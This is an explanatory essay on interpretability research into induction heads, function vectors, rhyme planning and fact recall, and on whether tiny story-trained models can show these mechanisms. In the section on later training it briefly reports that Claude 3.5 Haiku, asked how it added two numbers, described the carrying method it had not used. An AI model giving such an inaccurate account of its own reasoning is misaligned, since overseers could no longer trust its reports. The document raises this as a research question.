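
| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted vocabulary, 165M | 62% | 56% | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| Restricted vocabulary, 100M | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 55% |
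| Pythia-160M | 50% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 59% | 57% | 57% | 58% | 60% |

The paper concluded that learning from examples probably needs a larger model. The table is weak evidence for this, because Pythia-1B hardly benefits from examples either, so the tests may be bad at detecting the ability. The text could also explain the result, because the filter kept passages as short as 32 tokens and may have removed many of the longer stretches where earlier examples help to predict what comes later. The experiment measured abilities, not mechanisms, so a small model that matches Pythia-1B's score may use different mechanisms.

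### Heads that carry a task

Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should continue with "small". An induction head can't supply this answer by copying, because "small" hasn't occurred in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

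To find the heads responsible, researchers first record a head's average output $\bar a$ on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert $\bar a$ in place of the head's output. The head's score is

$$S=f_y(\text{shuffled prompt, with }\bar a)-f_y(\text{shuffled prompt}),$$

where $f_y$ is the model's output for the correct answer. A high score means that this head alone restores some of the missing information about the task.

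*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models trained on natural text, including seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, in most models a typical head from one group scored higher on the other measure than about 90% of all heads. Removing induction heads can therefore accidentally remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

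To separate the effects of the two types of head, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in every prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. This difference grew with model size, and in Pythia-70M the two types of head had similar effects.

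Pythia-70M has so few heads that its top 2% is a single head. Its function-vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function-vector heads to emerge. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, had low scores too, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model is too small. Still, Pythia-70M was trained on the same varied text as the larger Pythia models, so its size or depth is a more likely reason for its low scores than its training data.

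Stories also rarely list several examples of one task, and a story model's training may end too soon for some mechanisms to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Those 16,000 steps cover some 34 billion tokens, or roughly 70 passes over TinyStories.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also suggest that these heads may perform both functions, with induction scores falling because the heads' attention has to serve more purposes. If their conjecture is right, the induction heads in a story model could be an early stage of something that larger models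 develop further.

### Is the induction head still the explanation of in-context learning?

The answer depends on how in-context learning is defined. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. Yin and Steinhardt compared this measure with accuracy on tasks that include examples in the prompt. They found that in models with more than about 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the token-prediction measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Ablating function-vector heads had the larger effect on task accuracy.

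In models below 160 million parameters, ablating either type of head affected the first measure no more than ablating random heads. This seems to conflict with Olsson and colleagues' ablations, but their clearest results came from models without MLPs. In models with MLPs, attention heads and MLPs can produce in-context learning together, so head ablations are harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt also did not ablate heads that scored high on both measures, which would reduce the effect of their ablations.

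Induction heads therefore explain well how a model continues a repeated sequence, but they don't explain well how a large model learns an unfamiliar task from ten examples. An induction head in a story model is evidence only about how models continue repeated sequences. The ablations on artificial sequences in larger models don't contradict this, because those tasks involved repeated patterns and some of the ablated heads may also carry function vectors.

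### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, chooses the second line's rhyme in advance and writes towards it. After a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two.

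When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, so that it led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the features.

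In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so there is no backward planning.

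In their simplest test, the model has to name a profession. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always wrote "a", the more common word. Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The 4B and 8B models did much better when the researchers made the features for the planned word five times as active, so they had some of the mechanism.

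The Qwen models planned less when writing couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This showed forward planning but little backward planning, because the words before the rhyme didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the plan?* and reached a different conclusion. They call implicit planning universal, and found it even in the smallest models, though weaker. They added a vector to the activations at the end of a couplet's first line to push the model towards another rhyme. To check whether the second line led up to its rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's final word, and had the model fill in the ending. Every model produced a word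 with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

The studies disagree about planning partly because they use different standards. Hanna and Ameisen report how often a model gets "an" right, while Maar and colleagues report whether their intervention changes the balance between "a" and "an" at all, which it did in all 23 models. The fill-in test may also pick up shared subject matter, since a line about the moon makes "light" a likely ending whether or not the model planned it.

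Models also differ in where they get the rhyme from when writing a poem. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, where five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Llama-3.1-70B, because those models attended to the rhyming word itself while writing. A classifier could still read the rhyme from the line break in the largest models of all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts. Still, Llama-3.1-70B lacks this mechanism despite being larger than Gemma-3-27B, so size can't be the only cause.

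Some models seem to improvise rather than plan ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which answered with a line ending in "a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

### Can a tiny network prepare for later tokens?

The smallest models in these rhyme studies have at least 0.6 billion parameters, many times more than any tiny story model. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested much smaller networks for a more basic ability, which is to compute things at one position that are useful only at later ones.

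They began with a two-layer toy model of width 128 that receives a sequence of random numbers $x_1,x_2,\dots$. The correct output at position $n$ is usually just $x_n$, but with probability $p$ it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network. The network can more easily compute each sine when its number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the current answer. To measure how much this matters, Wu and colleagues also trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions can't change the computation at earlier ones.

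With $p=0.01$, a sine has a 90% chance of never being needed. The normally trained model prepared it anyway and reached a scaled loss of 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, close to the 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. So a tiny network can prepare for later positions when this helps on the task, at least if the current answer requires little computation.

The effect was smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. Without any information from earlier tokens, the loss was 5.33. Most of what the model gains from context therefore comes from information that was already useful when the model computed it. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the benefit of preparing information for later tokens grew with model size. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the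 existing Pythia models instead of training new ones, so part of this trend may reflect how well each size adapts to myopic training.

Together, the results suggest that the size a model needs in order to plan depends on its training text. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so a model acquires it only after exhausting simpler ways of lowering its loss. A larger model reaches that point sooner, and training on text in which planning helps more often should lower the size required. Researchers could test this by training story models of several sizes on rhyming stories with a small vocabulary. If a 30-million-parameter model trained this way planned its rhymes, the usual training text would explain why story models don't plan.

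### Facts and languages outside the stories

TinyStories contains few facts by design, so if a model trained on it fails to recall facts, that reveals little about the model's capacity. Larger models can combine facts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Alongside this two-step route, the model also uses a direct one from Dallas to Austin.

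Story models may still have a simpler form of recall, because predicting the stories requires linking tiredness with going to bed and hunger with looking for food. Recalling a single fact doesn't seem to need a very large model, since Pythia-160M can complete some simple statements about capitals. Two-step recall favours deeper models because the network has to find "Texas" before it can look up the capital. Researchers could test whether story models lack two-step recall because of their training data or their depth by adding invented countries and capitals to the stories and varying the number of layers. Even if a story model learned two-step recall, its mechanism might differ from the one in larger models, since Venkatesh found that the most important layer for recall changes between two sizes of Qwen.

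Tiny models probably lack features that work across languages, both because their training stories are in English and because the models are small. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Such features wouldn't help a model predict English stories. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, especially between languages with different alphabets. A tiny model trained on stories in several languages might therefore still use separate features for each language.

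### Behaviour that comes from later training

After their initial training on text, chat assistants go through instruction training, which teaches them to answer requests, and safety training, which teaches them, for example, to refuse dangerous ones. A model trained only on stories has had neither, so researchers can't use it to study how refusal works. The TinyStories variant with instructions comes closest to instruction training, but it contains only requests for stories, none of which the model is meant to refuse.

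Some questions about honesty also require studying an assistant model. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A story model can't explain its answers, so researchers can't use one to study mismatches between a model's explanation and its computation.

Later training can also strengthen existing mechanisms. Maar and colleagues tested almost all of their models with and without instruction training, and the trained versions generally rhymed better and scored higher on planning. The untrained versions also showed planning, so it doesn't require instruction training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might increase the pressure to plan. In ordinary training, the model always receives the correct preceding words, so wrongly predicting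 "a" before "accountant" doesn't affect the words it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own output and has to continue from its mistakes.

Researchers could fine-tune a story model to decline certain requests, such as those for stories about dragons. But the model might learn to refuse simply by detecting the word "dragon", and studying it would then teach researchers little about how an assistant judges whether an unfamiliar request is harmful.

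### Why recent studies use larger models

Researchers need a model that shows the behaviour they want to explain. Hanna and Ameisen chose simple tasks because even Qwen-3 14B struggles with more complex planning, such as working backwards to justify an answer it has already chosen. They used a single model family to compare sizes while changing little else. Maar and colleagues wanted to check whether the rhyming results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights aren't public, held across a wide range of open models.

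The available tools also influence which models researchers study. Transcoders already existed for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but not for comparable families. Training the more elaborate kind that Lindsey and colleagues used takes days on an expensive processor, even for one modest-sized model. Studies of in-context learning sometimes start with smaller models. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares four training curricula at each of three model sizes, with the same compute for each curriculum, but its smallest model still has 130 million parameters.

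The lower size limit in these studies is therefore partly a practical decision. Nobody has reported planned rhymes in models below a billion parameters, but hardly anyone has looked, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that smaller models can't plan them.
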